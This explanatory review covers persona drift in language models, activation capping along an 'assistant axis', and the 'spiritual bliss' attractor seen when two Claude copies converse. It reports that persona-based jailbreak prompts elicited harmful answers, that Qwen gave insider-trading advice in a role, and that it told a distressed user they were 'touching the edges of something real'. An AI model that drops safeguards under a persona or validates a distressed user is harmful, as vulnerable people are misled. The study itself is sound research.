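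Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in their assistant persona. The models drifted from it after users disclosed distress, asked for a particular author's voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu's team conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message. If so, much of the drift is a response to how the user has steered the conversation. The 10% figure is consistent with this, because successive messages are usually similar, so there is little movement to predict.

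A conversation can also move a model back towards its assistant persona. When prompted to act as an information broker for insider traders, Qwen gave unethical advice at first. Several requests for ordinary explanations then moved it back towards the assistant persona, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

Coding sessions often run much longer than fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at different points in a real coding session of 1,242 turns. Drift was common but varied greatly between models. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully an assistant), the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points.

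### Keeping activations within a normal range

Across all the roles, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers to the next question (0.39 to 0.52). Leaving the assistant persona isn't harmful in itself, though. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers.

To limit the movement, Lu's team set a floor τ for the position *p* on the axis. Whenever the position falls below the floor, the program adds just enough of the axis *v* to the activation *h* to bring it back:

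$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \max(0,\ \tau - p)\,v$$

If the floor is 5, an activation at 2 moves up by 3, and one at 7 stays as it is. The researchers put the floor near the assistant's typical position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested this on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. These prompts originally succeeded at least 65% of the time, so at least a quarter probably still worked. The researchers chose the best of many settings, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

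The floor doesn't correct every behaviour change that accompanies movement along the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 32B on different descriptions of AI users, and all of them moved away from the assistant end. Adding the floor hardly changed their learned behaviour. The average transfer fell from $4.01 to $3.29 for the version trained on the antisocial description, which had moved furthest, and from $5.78 to $5.55 for the prosocial one.

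### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic also tested what happens when nobody wants anything from the model, unlike in the conversations above. It described the results in a May 2025 system card, which is a report on a model's testing. Its researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4, gave them minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk. They counted words across 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

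In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic themes. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

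People sometimes misreport these figures. For example, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that 90% of conversations followed the whole progression to symbols, but the system card gives that figure only for conversations that turned to the topic of consciousness.

The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, an average of 96 times in each, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Spiral emoji averaged 15 per conversation, but about nine-tenths of them came from a single conversation that contained 2,725.

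When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after thanking each other and before saying anything spiritual. But the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in them.

### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model.

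| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | cosmic affirmations and emoji (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | how performative the exchange is (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty about its experience (50%) | talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

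The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on such conversations.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) still found the state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as in Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but three other models mostly didn't reach it. The disagreement with Anthropic about Sonnet 4.5 may be partly due to different definitions. The paper's judge model counted any spiritual convergence or compression into symbols, whereas Anthropic put exchanges of single emoji in a separate category. The instructions also differed.

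By 2026, human text no longer lacked examples of this situation, because people had published and discussed the Opus 4 transcripts for over a year. Newer models may have learned from this text how such conversations are supposed to go, so the result for other companies' models is weaker evidence that they would reach the state independently.

### Each reply as evidence

The law of accumulating evidence that Bigelow's group measured implies that each reply in a given style should make the next more likely to continue in it. A human user can interrupt this process by asking for a checklist. When two copies of a model talk to each other, each responds to the other's drifted reply, which can reinforce the drift.

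Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide some evidence that the conversation itself affects a model's answers. They placed finished conversations that models had held with themselves before questions about worldview, then compared the answers with those given without a conversation. On average, six models became less inclined to explain the world mechanistically and more inclined to call nature conscious. The opening instruction alone changed fewer answers.

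This can explain why a manner persists, but not why the models adopt this one. Two AI systems without a task may have little to discuss except themselves. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single models also converge on reports of experience when a prompt keeps directing them to their own processing, so a second speaker isn't necessary.

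The copies may fall nearly silent because they have to continue after the conversation is over. People rarely exchange twenty more messages after saying goodbye, so the training data contain few examples of what comes next. Blessings, poems and silence are among the few things that would fit. When the copies could leave, they did so before the spiritual phase, which supports this idea. Claude Mythos Preview's circular talk also supports it, because it was mostly about failing to finish the conversation.

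### Small leanings that reinforce each other

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that Claude has a slight "hippie" bias that builds up when two copies talk to each other. It compares this to repeatedly asking an AI to recreate its own last picture.

Suppose that the warmth of a message is a number, with 0 for neutral. Each reply adds 1 unit of the model's own warmth and keeps a share *g* of the warmth in the message it answers:

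$$w_n = 1 + g\,w_{n-1}$$

With a human who always writes neutral messages, the model's replies stay at 1. Between two copies, the result depends on *g*:

| Reply | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 164.5 |

The same slight leaning can therefore have a small or a very large effect. When *g* is below 1, the warmth settles at 1/(1 − *g*), wherever it starts. With *g* = 0.9, a conversation that opens very cold, at −20, reaches a warmth of 8.7 by the thirtieth reply.

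Ko and Geiping found a similar pattern in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Conversations between copies of the same model began in much the same region of an embedding space, then separated into regions typical of each model. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The debates covered topics such as social policy, so the result supports amplification in general but provides little evidence about spirituality.

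In debates between different models, Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The formula can reproduce this imbalance. Suppose one model adds 1 and keeps 0.2 of the previous turn's value, while another adds nothing and keeps 0.9. When each talks to a copy of itself, they settle at 1.25 and 0. When they talk to each other, they settle at about 1.22 and 1.10, so the second model changes far more than the first.

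In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish discuss an objection to this account. If each copy exaggerates the other's last message, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it winds down instead. Fish, who works at Anthropic, also points out that the conversation passes through distinct phases.

Amplification could produce silence if each model also tends to write slightly less than its partner. If every reply is 10% shorter than the last, a 200-word message shrinks to about 8 words after 30 replies. But this formula doesn't explain why the shrinking starts only late in the conversation. A plausible cause is that little is left to discuss by then.

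### Warmth from post-training

Amplification needs an initial tendency, and Bowman, also at Anthropic, thinks Claude learned during fine-tuning to steer conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction. But he warns that successive Claude models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The same caution applies to explaining why the blissful ending disappeared.

The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* shows that models with other tendencies drift toward other behavior. Two copies of GPT-5.2 talking to each other kept designing frameworks and procedures. When told to discuss climbing, they ended up repeating that grades are local. When told not to design systems, they still built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. They stayed on the subject only when the prompt both told them to discuss climbing and banned designing systems.

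The post also tested versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved during post-training. Versions from the stage that trains on example answers repeated paragraphs of polite assistance word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations consisted of lines such as "Just being. Together." The calm manner appeared late in post-training, which counts against the author's suggestion that the models are falling back into base-model behaviour, though five conversations is a small sample and it is unclear what in the training caused the change.

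Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose when Lu's team steered them far from the assistant end of the assistant axis, which suggests that the copies may have left the assistant persona altogether. If the state is instead an excess of the assistant's warmth, the activations should stay near the assistant end. Measuring where each reply in a self-conversation falls on the axis would help decide between these accounts, but it would require an open model that reaches the state, such as Qwen3 235B.

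### What people would do

None of these studies includes a human baseline. Readers of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggested comparing the models with two bored people in neighbouring cells, or with two people in sensory deprivation tanks who can only talk by radio. But those people would also get hungry, tired and distressed, and one reader noted that changing bodily needs keep moving people on to new topics.

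Existing human writing offers partial comparisons. In long correspondences, two people's styles converge over many messages, but each letter can include outside news. Improvised theatre is closer to the amplification example because performers usually accept what their partner offers and add to it, though they also have an audience and want the scene to develop. Contemplative dialogues could show how well Claude's late messages match an existing genre, but not how often people drift into it, since the participants chose the subject.

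A fair test would have pairs of people chat by text only, with the same instructions and number of turns as the models. Some pairs should be as alike as possible, such as twins or members of the same religious order, because two copies of a model share all their leanings. The test should also vary the instructions. One reader found the usual ones "vaguely hippie-ish" and proposed telling the models plainly that this is a test of what they write in a loop.

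Researchers would also have to count words relative to the length of each text, because Anthropic's 96 mentions of "consciousness" are an average per conversation and can't be compared with counts from letters or scripts of a different length. Finally, the human participants would need the same freedom to leave as the models. People can usually leave an ordinary conversation, so the closest comparison is the version in which Claude Opus 4 could stop, where it usually said thank you and left.
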